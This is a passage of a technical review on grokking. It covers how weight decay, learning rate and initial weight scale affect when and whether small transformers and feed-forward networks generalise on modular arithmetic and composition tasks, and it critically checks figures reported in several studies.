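Decay strength can determine whether a network learns either circuit, even if it does not change which one needs smaller weights. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on 80 of the 100 sums modulo 10. A run counted as successful if its best accuracy on the other 20 sums reached 70%. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied decay in two larger networks trained on 20% of the sums modulo 97, with three runs per decay value. One was a transformer trained with AdamW. The other was a four-layer feed-forward network, which has no attention, trained using gradient descent with momentum.

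| Study and network | Weight decay | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Ootani, transformer | 0 | 20% |
| | 0.01 | 27% |
| | 0.1 | 90% |
| | 1.0 | 0% |
| Manir and Rupa, transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 |
| | 0.1 to 5.0 | 3 of 3 at each value |
| Manir and Rupa, feed-forward | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 |
| | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 |
| | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3 of 3 at each value |
| | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 at each value |

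Ootani gives ten runs for each decay value, but ten runs cannot produce a success rate of 27%. That figure matches a separate experiment at the same decay, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded. For a decay of 0.1, Ootani lists a 90% success rate in the table but describes all ten runs as successful in a caption. The high rate is well supported, however, because in another experiment at this value 86 of 100 runs succeeded on one type of processor and 85 of 100 on another. The zero at a decay of 1.0 appears to come from only ten runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 28%. But the runs did not come close to succeeding, since their average best accuracy was 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing digits.

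These small networks also differ from the ones the theory was based on. Their accuracy on unseen sums rose soon after their training accuracy, with no long period of memorising, and their representations of the digits did not form the clean circle that Nanda and colleagues found. The study therefore shows how decay affects whether a network generalises, but provides little evidence about competition between the two circuits.

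Too much weight decay prevents learning because a network can also lower its penalty by setting all its weights to zero. It then gives each of the 113 answers the same probability, so its cross-entropy is ln 113 ≈ 4.73 and its penalty is zero. Any solution with (α/2)‖θ‖² above 4.73 has a higher total loss than this, even if all its answers are right. Doubling α halves the largest squared norm a solution can have without exceeding that loss, so with enough decay neither circuit can do better than the zero-weight network.

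Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, describe how this happens during training, for simple networks with a squared-error loss and an L2 penalty of strength λ. The penalty stops the network from matching its targets exactly. In a two-layer network, the share of the target that remains unlearned is

2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how strongly the network's current features can move its output in a direction that the rule needs. The remaining error makes these features grow, while decay shrinks them. They balance at

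Λ = −λ + √(λ² + A)

where A depends on the size of the target and on how strongly the error drives growth. If A is 1, the network reproduces 98% of the target at λ = 0.01, 82% at 0.1 and only 17% at 1. Above a critical decay, the features stay too weak for the network to generalise, and stronger decay can prevent it from fitting even the training data. Pracher and colleagues trained feed-forward networks at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and decay and found the predicted regions of success and failure. Transformers, which do not satisfy the theory's assumptions, showed a similar pattern.

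At a weight decay of 0.002, Manir and Rupa's feed-forward networks could not fit even the training sums. With the same decay, a narrower, two-layer network trained at a lower learning rate generalised in four of five runs. The level at which decay becomes harmful therefore depends on the network and the rest of the training set-up, and even 5.0 was below that level for Manir and Rupa's transformer.

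In an older explanation, *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to a mismatch between training and test loss as the overall weight norm changes. Networks with large norms can fit the training data without generalising, and decay slowly brings the norm down into a range where they generalise. Decay that is too strong would push it below that range. Manir and Rupa found some support for this in five networks of equal width. The networks' typical weight size started between 0.12 and 0.21 and had fallen to between 0.016 and 0.025 by the time they generalised. But decay lowers the norm anyway, so this result does not show that reaching the range caused the networks to generalise.

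### Why the general rule comes second

Varma and colleagues left open why training learns the general circuit more slowly. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that this depends partly on the size of the network. They trained small transformers on modular division and measured how long each size took to generalise. They timed memorising separately by training on random answers containing the same amount of information. The smallest networks that learned the task generalised faster than they could memorise and showed no delay, even when they were large enough to store the whole training set. As the networks grew, memorising sped up more than generalising, until memorising came first.

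The size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which the delay began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten values of p, but was typically about 48% larger. These results support the third condition and show that it is not a fixed property of the task. They do not explain why the general rule is slow to learn in larger networks.

In the theory by Pracher and colleagues, once a network has fitted its training data, only the small error left by weight decay still drives the general features, so they grow slowly. Other researchers have derived formulas for the length of the delay. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) explains grokking in two-layer networks by three successive stages of feature learning rather than by competition between a fast circuit and a slow one. In the last stage, the features already learned change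 the gradient so that it moves the network towards learning the missing ones.

Networks can also learn the general rule without weight decay. The first reported case of grokking used none, and Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout and still saw grokking in all three runs at dropout probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. With an L1 penalty, they saw no grokking at any of the three strengths they tried. The efficiency theory covers only parameter norm, so it does not explain the result with dropout.

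It is also unclear how far the theory extends beyond arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found grokking on images, film reviews and molecular data, but it was weaker there and required an unusual training set-up. Varma and colleagues point out that a language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and that these probably differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. Their explanation of the sudden jump assumes two families of circuits with none in between. If a task also has partial rules that cover some unseen cases, a network could move through them one at a time, and the theory would no longer predict a single sharp change.

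## Modular addition: predicting when the general rule appears

Circuit efficiency can explain why a network ends up using the general rule, but not how many training steps the change takes. Several theories now predict the length of this delay. In all of them, it is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, but the other factors that affect it differ between theories.

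### Fast fitting, then slow drift

Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that some networks generalise late if they start with large weights and train with weak weight decay. Such a network stays for a long time near a solution that relies on its initial features, then changes abruptly to one with a small norm. Boursier and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result for very weak decay and very small steps. The network first follows the path it would have taken without decay, until it fits the data. It then moves slowly towards solutions that fit equally well but have smaller norms, over a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay. Musat, in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), also describes the slow phase as reducing the norm while the training loss stays at zero. This description is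 only approximate for cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero.

A model with two weights shows why the drift can matter. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is always x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Training soon brings w₁ close to 1, but the training data contain no information about w₂. If w₂ starts at 1, the model fits the training data but fails on new examples where x₂ is not 0. Only weight decay changes w₂, multiplying it by (1 − sλ) at each step, where s is the learning rate and λ is the decay. With s = 0.001 and λ = 1, w₂ takes about 2,300 steps to fall to 0.1. Halving either s or λ doubles the number of steps.

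Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this kind of problem exactly for models that are linear in their weights and have a squared-error loss. The solution includes momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. Only weight directions that affect unseen inputs but not the training predictions produce the late improvement. With an L2 penalty, a weight component q in one of these directions follows

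qₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − sλ)qₖ − βqₖ₋₁

When the penalty is weak, the number of steps needed to shrink q from q₀ to a small value ε is about

(1 − β)/(sλ) · ln(q₀/ε)

With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, w₂ would reach 0.1 in a little over 200 steps instead of 2,300, because momentum accumulates the penalty's gradient. If decay shrinks the weights directly, momentum does not speed up the decay.

Kim also trained networks on modular addition. Their delays closely followed the predicted scaling, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes compared with a predicted 1. But Kim's theory does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the formation of new features, or the sudden jump in test accuracy.

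### A law for the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed a formula for networks trained with weight decay:

delay ∝ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post)

V_mem is the squared parameter norm when training accuracy reaches 99%, V_post is the squared norm after the network has generalised, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. The proof determines the delay only up to a constant factor and assumes the network behaves almost linearly once it has memorised the data.

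At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the average log ratio in Truong and colleagues' transformers was 2.28, which corresponds to a roughly tenfold fall in squared norm. Decay alone multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step and the squared norm by about 0.998, so γ is 0.002 and the fall should take about 1,140 steps. The published results imply an actual delay of about 990 steps. Truong and colleagues set the basic rate at sλ, the learning rate times the weight decay, which is 0.001. This is half the rate at which the squared norm shrinks under decay alone.

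Agreement at one setting is weak evidence, so they varied the decay, with ten runs at each value. They multiplied each delay by the decay and divided the result by the log ratio. If the law is right, this normalised delay should be the same at every decay value, and with pure shrinkage it would be 500.

| Weight decay | Log ratio | Steps under pure shrinkage | Steps implied by the results | Normalised delay |
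|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 9,700 | 12,100 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 3,950 | 4,200 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2,400 | 2,150 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 2.28 | 1,140 | 990 | 434 |

The normalised delay falls by about 30% across the table, which Truong and colleagues consider stable enough to support the full formula. However, the delay multiplied by the decay, without the log ratio, varies less, from about 990 to 1,260, so including the logarithm made the prediction worse in this experiment.

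Changing the learning rate caused a larger discrepancy. Cutting the rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, should have made training about 20 times as long, but the average number of steps before the network generalised, including memorisation, rose 119-fold, from 840 to about 100,000. One of the five runs at the lowest rate did not generalise.

The main evidence for the logarithm comes from 49 runs with seven moduli between 53 and 127. The measured delays correlated at 0.91 with those calculated from the norms. But from the smallest modulus to the largest, the average measured delay fell by a factor of 3.6, while the calculated delay fell by only 1.7. Modular multiplication fits less well. With a modulus of 97, its delay was about 3.5 times that of addition, but its log ratio was only about 20% larger.

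The law did correctly predict that one task would show no delay. In that task, the network had to decide whether three particular bits, hidden among 20 to 40, contained an odd number of 1s. The norm ended higher than when the network first fitted the training data, so generalisation did not have to wait for the norm to fall. On average, the networks generalised no later than they fitted the training data.

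Truong and colleagues also trained networks with a weight decay of 0.01, but for only 15,000 steps, which is too few to show whether the networks would generalise. With a log ratio of 2, pure shrinkage would take 100,000 steps at that decay. They report that these networks did not generalise, and say that the networks had no norm gap to drive the change.

### From a formula to a forecast

The formula alone cannot forecast when the general rule will appear, because the final norm is unknown when a network has only just memorised its data. Truong and colleagues therefore devised a procedure that uses three inputs available at that point. Across 60 runs, its forecasts had a mean absolute error of 34.6%.

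They revised the law two months later. In the new version, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, replaced the final norm with a threshold V*, the squared norm at which accuracy on unseen sums jumps:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*)/(2κsλ)

The correction κ accounts for the difference between shrinkage under AdamW and under weight decay alone. It was about 0.24 for one-layer transformers, so their norms shrank at about a quarter of the rate expected from decay alone. The earlier paper reported that AdamW sped up shrinkage by 41%, relative to a baseline of sλ. Relative to the higher baseline of 2sλ, its fitted rate was also slower than decay alone, by about 30%. The two papers fitted different curves to the norm, which may explain part of the remaining difference between their rates.

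After measuring κ and V* at one setting, the researchers predicted the delays in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%. The longest of these delays was 41 times the shortest. Repeated runs at the same setting differ by about 20%, so there was little room to improve the forecast. The error rose to 23.3% when they included other tasks and architectures. The correction ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across architectures, and nobody has derived it from Adam's settings, so each new architecture needs its own calibration run.

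The follow-up also tested whether shrinkage causes the change. In six runs, the researchers either froze the norm or removed weight decay as soon as the network had memorised the sums. None of the six generalised, while all three unaltered runs did. In the altered runs, the weight vector turned by only about 12 degrees, compared with about 47 degrees in networks that generalised. A smaller norm is therefore not enough. The weights also have to change relative to one another, because shrinking them all by the same factor leaves many networks' answers unchanged.

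Three of the four authors of both papers work at a commercial research studio in Hanoi, and most of the evidence for the law comes from their own runs. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, provides an independent comparison. In four-layer transformers, raising the decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the average time to generalise from 1,090 epochs to 83. Above a threshold decay of 0.0158, the time fell in proportion to

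(λ − 0.0158)⁻⁰·⁷⁵⁷

The exponent is below 1, the value a simple inverse law would give. This does not clearly contradict the law, because Verma measured the total time, including memorisation, which need not shrink in proportion to 1/λ.

The shrinkage rate is a bigger problem for the law. Verma estimated that AdamW multiplied the rate by 18.6 in one run, compared with 1.41 in the first paper by Truong and colleagues. Estimates from five runs fell into two separate groups. Generalisation also does not always last. When Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, four did not keep their accuracy on unseen sums.

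### Growing features on the same timescale

Pracher and colleagues reach the same dependence on learning rate and decay by following the growth of features instead of the fall in norm. If Λ is again the strength of a useful feature and A measures how strongly the error left by weight decay can increase it, then

dΛ/dt = 2λ · [A/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

The factor λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, and each training step advances t in proportion to s, so the features grow on a timescale of 1/(sλ) steps. For weak decay and features that start near zero, solving the equation gives a delay of about

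ln(1/(1 − r²))/(4sλ)

where r is the feature strength needed to generalise, as a share of the maximum the network can reach. The delay is 0.26/(sλ) when r is 0.8 and 0.98/(sλ) when r is 0.99. It keeps growing as the required strength approaches the maximum.

The equation also predicts which networks will generalise within a fixed number of steps. When decay is weak, the boundary between networks that generalise in time and those that don't is a curve along which sλ is constant, so a network with half the learning rate needs twice the decay. Pracher and colleagues tested this on 1,890 transformers across a 42-by-45 grid of learning rates and decay strengths, and found that the time to generalise scaled as predicted. The boundary depends on the length of training, so a "critical" decay measured in short runs may only be the decay needed to generalise before training ends.

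This theory, unlike Kim's, suggests why accuracy jumps. The right answers' scores on unseen sums can rise smoothly, but the model gets a sum right only once the right answer scores higher than every wrong one. If many sums reach that point at similar feature strengths, accuracy rises abruptly.

Kim's linear model has fixed features, while the features in Pracher and colleagues' theory keep growing, yet both predict a delay proportional to 1/(sλ). Timing alone therefore cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. Their measurements inside feed-forward networks are better evidence for feature growth, because features suited to addition kept developing after training accuracy had reached 100%. The theories also multiply 1/(sλ) by different factors, so comparing those factors on the same runs would be a stronger test than checking the inverse scaling again.

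### Predicting whether there will be a delay

Song and Ye predicted the network size at which delays begin from the size at which memorising becomes as fast as learning the rule. They fitted formulas for the two learning times to modular division with ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, then extrapolated to larger moduli. From this, they predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no network size would show a delay in every run.

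The prediction was roughly right. With moduli of 193, 197 and 199, none of the tested sizes showed a delay in all ten runs. Five exceptions occurred at smaller moduli above the predicted limit, but all fell within the limit's 95% uncertainty interval of 149 to 193.

The learning times were less useful when Song and Ye varied weight decay. They could identify both the predicted and the actual size in only 19 of 42 combinations of modulus and decay. Across those 19, adding the predicted size to a model based on modulus and decay did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.504). In the original experiment, which used ten moduli and one decay strength, the predicted size had clearly improved on the modulus alone. The learning times therefore help explain where delays begin under one training set-up, but have not been shown to help when decay varies.

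### Grokking without weight decay

If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, a network trained without weight decay (λ = 0) should never generalise. Yet the first reported case of grokking used no weight decay. For at least two of six moduli, Song and Ye also found network sizes at which every run without weight decay generalised late, although these networks were still regularised by dropout.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) found that rounding errors can prevent grokking when there is no weight decay. Without it, the logits can keep growing after the network has fitted its training data. In 32-bit arithmetic, the right answer's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its logit exceeds a single rival's by about 17. That answer then contributes nothing to the gradient, and learning can stop before the general rule has formed.

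Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities with one that avoids this rounding problem, and networks then grokked without weight decay. Removing the part of the gradient that only scales up the weights made the networks generalise quickly. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue. The delay laws do not include this effect. A network's failure to grok without weight decay also does not by itself show that learning the general rule requires a penalty on the weight norm.

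### Changing the learning rule

A learning rule combines a method for computing each weight's learning signal with an optimiser that turns the signal into an update. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, compared learning rules on addition modulo 31, using a small feed-forward network. With Adam and no weight decay, none of five runs generalised within 15,000 epochs. The optimiser Nero led to generalisation without weight decay, but it constrains the weights directly.

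Other learning rules, including feedback alignment, failed even with weight decay. Feedback alignment sends errors backwards through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights. Sager and colleagues suggest that such a rule can counteract weight decay. In a simplified model, if the rule's signal has a constant part b that does not come from the loss gradient, the weights along directions that leave the training answers unchanged settle at −b/λ instead of shrinking to zero.

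To test this, they measured the norm of the weights along those directions in 27 runs, three for each of nine set-ups. At epoch 300, every run had 100% training accuracy and 0% accuracy on unseen sums. The norm along those directions was at most 22.0 in runs that later generalised and at least 27.7 in runs that never did. The total parameter norm did not separate the two groups at that stage.

This apparently reliable early forecast might only have been identifying the set-up, because each set-up had either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Sager and colleagues therefore varied one setting within a single rule. With Adam and a decay of 0.0001, the measure averaged 31.3, yet all five runs generalised. With a rule that added a fixed bias to the gradient, successful runs had values as high as 24.9 and unsuccessful runs as low as 18.6. The measure usually moved in the direction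 the weight-decay account predicts, but no common threshold predicted the outcome.

The learning rule also affected how a network implemented the general rule. With Adam and an L2 penalty, the network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron in that layer a learning signal of equal size, the figure rose to 254. Both networks added numbers by rotation, and their parameter norms differed by only a few percent. But the network that used fewer neurons learned subtraction in 640 further epochs, against 1,540 for the other, largely because it could recruit its nearly unused neurons. The norm and the general rule were therefore not enough to predict how quickly a network would learn a new task.

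## Composing rules: when transformers reason and when they memorise

Some tasks require a network to apply one rule and then another to the result. A transformer can learn each rule separately and chain them, or it can memorise the results for the combinations in its training data. Both solutions fit the training data, but only the first handles new combinations. Weight decay helps determine which solution the network learns, as it does in modular addition. The initialisation scale, which is the typical size of the random weights at the start of training, also affects the choice.

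One version of the task gives the network a key followed by two symbols. Each symbol stands for a fixed permutation, which replaces each key with another key or itself, and never replaces two keys with the same one. The network must apply the first symbol's permutation to the key, then the second symbol's to the result. Suppose there are four keys, numbered 1 to 4. Symbol P replaces each key with the next one, and 4 with 1. Symbol Q swaps 1 and 2 and leaves 3 and 4 unchanged.

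| Key | P | Q | P then Q | Q then P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

For the input "1 P Q", P gives 2 and Q turns the 2 into 1. Suppose training covers PP, QQ and QP but never PQ. A network that has learned what P and Q each do can still work out PQ, but one that has memorised a separate table for each pair has no table for PQ. If it used the QP table, it would be right only for key 3.

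### Small initial weights favour composing

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, used a task in which a network's answer shows which solution it has learned. The network applies a pair of symbols in order to a number from 20 to 99, called the key. The four symbols mean add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. In training, 14 of the 16 ordered pairs followed these rules. For "subtract 2, subtract 8", the researchers trained the network to subtract 6 in total instead of 10. They left the reverse order, "subtract 8, subtract 2", out of training. On that pair, a network that composes the rules subtracts 10, while one that treats both orders as the same pair subtracts 6.

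They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/dᵞ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger γ gives smaller initial weights. With 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and 0.008 at γ = 0.8.

Transformers with two to six layers learned to subtract 10 when their initial weights were small and to subtract 6 when they were larger. With the largest initial weights, deep networks failed even on pairs they had trained on. For each random seed, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the best accuracy for each of the two answers. The results therefore show what networks can learn at a given initial weight scale, which may differ from what they usually learn.

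The two kinds of network also moved information differently. In a two-layer network that subtracted 6, the first layer merged the two symbols, which made the two orders look almost alike, and the second layer brought in the key. In a network that subtracted 10, the first layer combined the key with each symbol separately, and the second layer merged the results.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, in which they left both orders of one pair of symbols out of training and also varied weight decay. At a decay of 0.01, networks with large initial weights did poorly on new inputs even when the pair was familiar. Networks with medium initial weights handled familiar pairs but failed on unseen ones, and those with small initial weights handled both. Raising the decay and shrinking the initial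 weights together moved networks from memorising to composing. In the earlier study, a higher learning rate had also favoured composing.

The initialisation scale thus acts as a regulariser, even though it adds nothing to the loss and directly sets only the starting point.

### Neurons that align

Zhang and colleagues suggest that small initial weights favour composing because they keep the network simple. Each neuron's input weights form a vector. When the initial weights are small, many of these vectors end up pointing in the same direction, which the researchers call condensation. If 200 neurons in a layer share only three directions, the layer responds to only three features of its input, much as if it had three neurons.

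On this account, a network that starts with tiny weights has little capacity and adds more only while errors remain. Learning four rules, one per symbol, fits the data with the least capacity. Treating both orders of a pair as the same would take ten rules, and memorising would take an entry for every input. A network with large initial weights already contains many different signals, so it can fit the data through small adjustments without finding the four rules.

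Zhang and colleagues saw some of this growth directly. In the numbers' internal representations, one direction strengthened first and others followed, until the network fitted the data. In the follow-up, they also measured the stable rank of a weight matrix A:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values of A) / (largest squared singular value of A)

The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. A matrix with 400 equal singular values has a stable rank of 400, and one with a single dominant value has a stable rank close to 1. The stable rank was lowest in the networks that composed.

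These measurements show that alignment and composing occur together, but training times give stronger evidence about what the network has learned. If it learns one rule per symbol, pairs that break the rules should slow it down. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on data with different numbers of rule-breaking pairs. Networks with small initial weights took longer to train when there were more of these pairs, while those with larger weights took about the same time regardless. When the only rule-breaking pairs combined "add 5" with "add 1", the networks with small initial weights were also slow to learn "add 5" twice and "add 1" twice. This would be expected if all these pairs share the same two rules, but it does not show that alignment causes the network to learn them.

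Alignment can also go too far. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained two-layer transformers on the permutation task with 16 keys and eight symbols, using 45 of the 64 ordered pairs for training and 19 for testing. A fifth of the way through training, Ali measured the effective number of directions, out of a possible 64, that the attention layers' value matrices used. This number is the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares.

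| Weight decay | Effective directions | Final accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 0.11 |

Each row averages eight runs. Networks composed rules best with an intermediate number of directions, so simplicity helped only up to a point. Random guessing among 16 keys would score 0.06, so even the networks that failed did slightly better than chance.

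### Tests closer to language

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two standard tests of composition, SCAN and COGS. In SCAN, a network translates commands into sequences of actions. In their version, "turn left" appeared in training only by itself, and the test used it inside longer commands. In COGS, a network translates sentences into a formal notation for their meaning, and the harder test set combines familiar words in new structures.

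On both, small initial weights with strong decay beat large initial weights with weak decay at every training set size. With 20,000 COGS examples, both set-ups scored above 99% on ordinary test sentences but differed clearly on the new structures. An ordinary test would have missed this difference, as it did in the parentheses experiment. The researchers changed the initial weights and the decay together, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

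Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to add numbers up to 999, leaving out sums in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. Networks with small initial weights or strong weight decay could generally solve the omitted sums, while those with large initial weights and weak decay did not solve them perfectly. On ordinary text and code, GPT-2 Medium models trained on 40 billion tokens predicted better with small initial weights. The advantage appeared after about 2 billion tokens on code alone and about 30 billion on a mixture of code and Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues take the earlier advantage on code as a sign that small weights help most with reasoning, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

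### When to apply weight decay

All these experiments kept the decay constant. Ali instead switched it on for only part of a 20,000-step run. To keep the total decay the same, Ali made it four times as strong when it lasted a quarter of the run and ten times as strong when it lasted a tenth. Each result is an average over three runs.

| Decay strength | When it applied | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
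|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | throughout | 0.91 |
| 0.004 | steps 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 0.004 | steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 0.004 | steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 steps, early | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 steps, middle | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 steps, late | 0.50 |

Decay for a quarter of training matched decay throughout, but the same amount applied only at the start gave no improvement. The total amount of decay cannot explain the outcome, because it was the same in every row except the first. Ali describes a critical window outside which decay has almost no effect, but the table supports this only for decay applied before the window. Ali writes in the introduction that accuracy for the latest window was at chance level, but the measured accuracy was 0.74.

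Average accuracy depended sharply on when the 5,000-step window started. When Ali moved the start from step 0 to step 100, accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.61, with large differences between runs. When the window started at step 400, accuracy reached 0.93.

Strong decay at the very start of training seems to do lasting harm, although Ali concludes that decay in the first quarter "does literally nothing". The decay windows from step 0 to 5,000 and from step 400 to 5,400 share 4,600 steps. If decay in the first 400 steps had no effect, the earlier window should have worked almost as well as the later one, especially since 2,000 steps in the middle of training were enough. Constant decay also covers the first steps, but at a quarter of the strength. In a separate experiment, constant decay of 0.003 or more also failed, except possibly with small initial weights. The simplest reading is that a network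 can tolerate strong decay only once it has begun to learn. A direct test would compare decay of 0.004 from step 400 to the end with the same decay from step 0.

The strength of the decay is uncertain. The paper's update rule multiplies it by the learning rate of 0.003, so a complete window would shrink the weights by only about 6%, which seems too little to have such large effects. If the code left out the learning rate, decay would remove 0.4% of each weight per step, or 80% over the first 400 steps, not counting what the gradient adds back. Early decay would then resemble starting with much smaller weights.

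### Moderate initial weights and other set-ups

Networks with smaller initial weights generalised less reliably in Ali's experiments. Ali drew the weights with standard deviation g/√d, so here a larger g means larger weights, and trained 12 networks at each scale with a well-placed window of decay. All 12 scored above 0.5 on unseen pairs at both g = 1.1 and g = 0.7, with averages of 0.97 and 0.85 respectively. At g = 0.5, only eight scored above 0.5, with some reaching 0.99, and the other four scored between 0.18 and 0.27.

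The two studies covered different ranges of initial weights, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the advice to start small. For a layer with 64 inputs, g from 0.5 to 1.1 corresponds to γ from about 0.67 down to 0.48 on the scale used by Zhang and colleagues. Their clearest examples of composing were at γ = 0.8, which means smaller initial weights. Small initial weights may also need more training time, and the networks in their 2024 study trained for about 90,000 steps, compared with Ali's 20,000. The tasks differ too. A network can arrange numbers in order when it learns to add and subtract fixed amounts, but random permutations have no such order.

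The timing effect partly held when the network depth or optimiser changed. In four-layer networks, windows in the middle of training gave accuracies of 0.46 to 0.54, while an early window gave 0.10 and constant decay gave 0.15. Constant decay was therefore a good baseline only in the two-layer networks. With plain gradient descent plus momentum instead of AdamW, a middle window reached 0.99, an early one 0.32 and constant decay 0.52. When Ali repeated constant decay with AdamW for this comparison, average accuracy was 0.77 instead of 0.91, which shows how much averages over three runs can vary.

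### Two learning speeds

Ali explains the window with a simplified linear model that has two ways to produce an answer. For key k and symbols i and j, its output is

Mᵢⱼeₖ + (uⱼᵀW₂uᵢ)W₁eₖ

The vectors eₖ, uᵢ and uⱼ represent the key and the two symbols. Each pair of symbols has its own table Mᵢⱼ, while all pairs share W₁ and W₂. The first term represents memorising, and the second is meant to represent composing.

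The tables learn at a rate σ that does not depend on the initial weights. The second term multiplies two matrices, so it learns slowly when they start small, as the general rule did in the simulation by Varma and colleagues. Its rate is

c · g² · σ

where c is about 1/64 in Ali's set-up. Halving the initial weights makes composing four times slower but leaves memorising unchanged. Between the two learning times, the tables have formed and the shared matrices are still growing. Decay in this period shrinks the tables, which brings back some training error, and the shared matrices can then learn to correct it. Before this period, according to the theory, decay shrinks both parts equally and favours neither.

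However, the model cannot compose the permutations in the task, because the expression in brackets is a single number. For any given key, the second term lies along the same line whatever the symbols are, so it can select at most two answers, one when the number is positive and one when it is negative.

The match with the experiments is also weaker than it looks. Ali estimates that the critical period starts after 200 to 500 steps, close to the observed boundary, and ends after 12,000 to 15,000. But with c = 1/64 and g = 0.8, the end time should be 100 times the start time, or at least 20,000 steps. The theorem that early decay has no effect applies only when the decay ends before the critical period begins, so it doesn't cover a window that runs to step 5,000. It is still plausible that a solution built from a product of small weights takes longer to learn, which could explain why small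 initial weights often did not succeed within a fixed number of steps.

### Where the window did not appear

Ali found no benefit from limiting weight decay to part of training on addition modulo 67. Networks with constant decay generalised after about 700 steps, while those with decay only between 10% and 60% of training took about 3,500. This fits the theories in which networks generalise only after sustained shrinkage of their weights. But it is a weak test of timing, because at the paper's usual training lengths the limited decay started at step 1,500 or 2,000, after the networks with constant decay had already generalised. Ali also tested only one such period on this task.

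No schedule worked on SCAN. Ali used a version in which "jump" appears only by itself in training, and no network produced a fully correct action sequence for the longer commands. The share of correct individual actions was 0.49 without decay and 0.55 to 0.57 with it, regardless of when Ali applied it. Zhang and colleagues tested a different command with a different architecture, so the two SCAN results do not conflict. Ali interprets this to mean that timing matters only when a network can reach both solutions.

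The evidence for the window comes from one author and from networks with an internal width of 64, mostly with three or four runs per setting. It shows that the timing of decay can change the solution in this task, but it gives little guidance on when to apply decay in a large language model.

### Facts stored as a map

A network can also chain facts that it has only memorised, and regularisation does not obviously explain why. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers on the edges of a graph, which are the links between its points, or nodes. No edge follows from the others, so the network has to memorise them all, and a lookup table would be enough to store them.

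The main graph is a star with thousands of arms, each a chain of arbitrarily named nodes leading out from the centre. The network trained on every edge in both directions. For 75% of the arms, it also learned to name the first node when given the last. It was tested on the same task for the remaining arms. If the network stored the edges in a lookup table, it would have to trace each arm back one edge at a time, in up to ten steps, without writing any of them down. Learning these steps from the final answer alone should be extremely hard, because getting only some of them right earns no credit.

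Yet on graphs with tens of thousands of nodes, transformers reached accuracies of up to 100%, where guessing would succeed once in several thousand attempts. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded. The models succeeded because the last and first nodes of an arm had similar embeddings (the vectors that represent the nodes), so the network could match them in a single step. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, the transformer failed even after 50,000 epochs.

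The researchers contrast two ways to score node v as a neighbour of node u:

lookup: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

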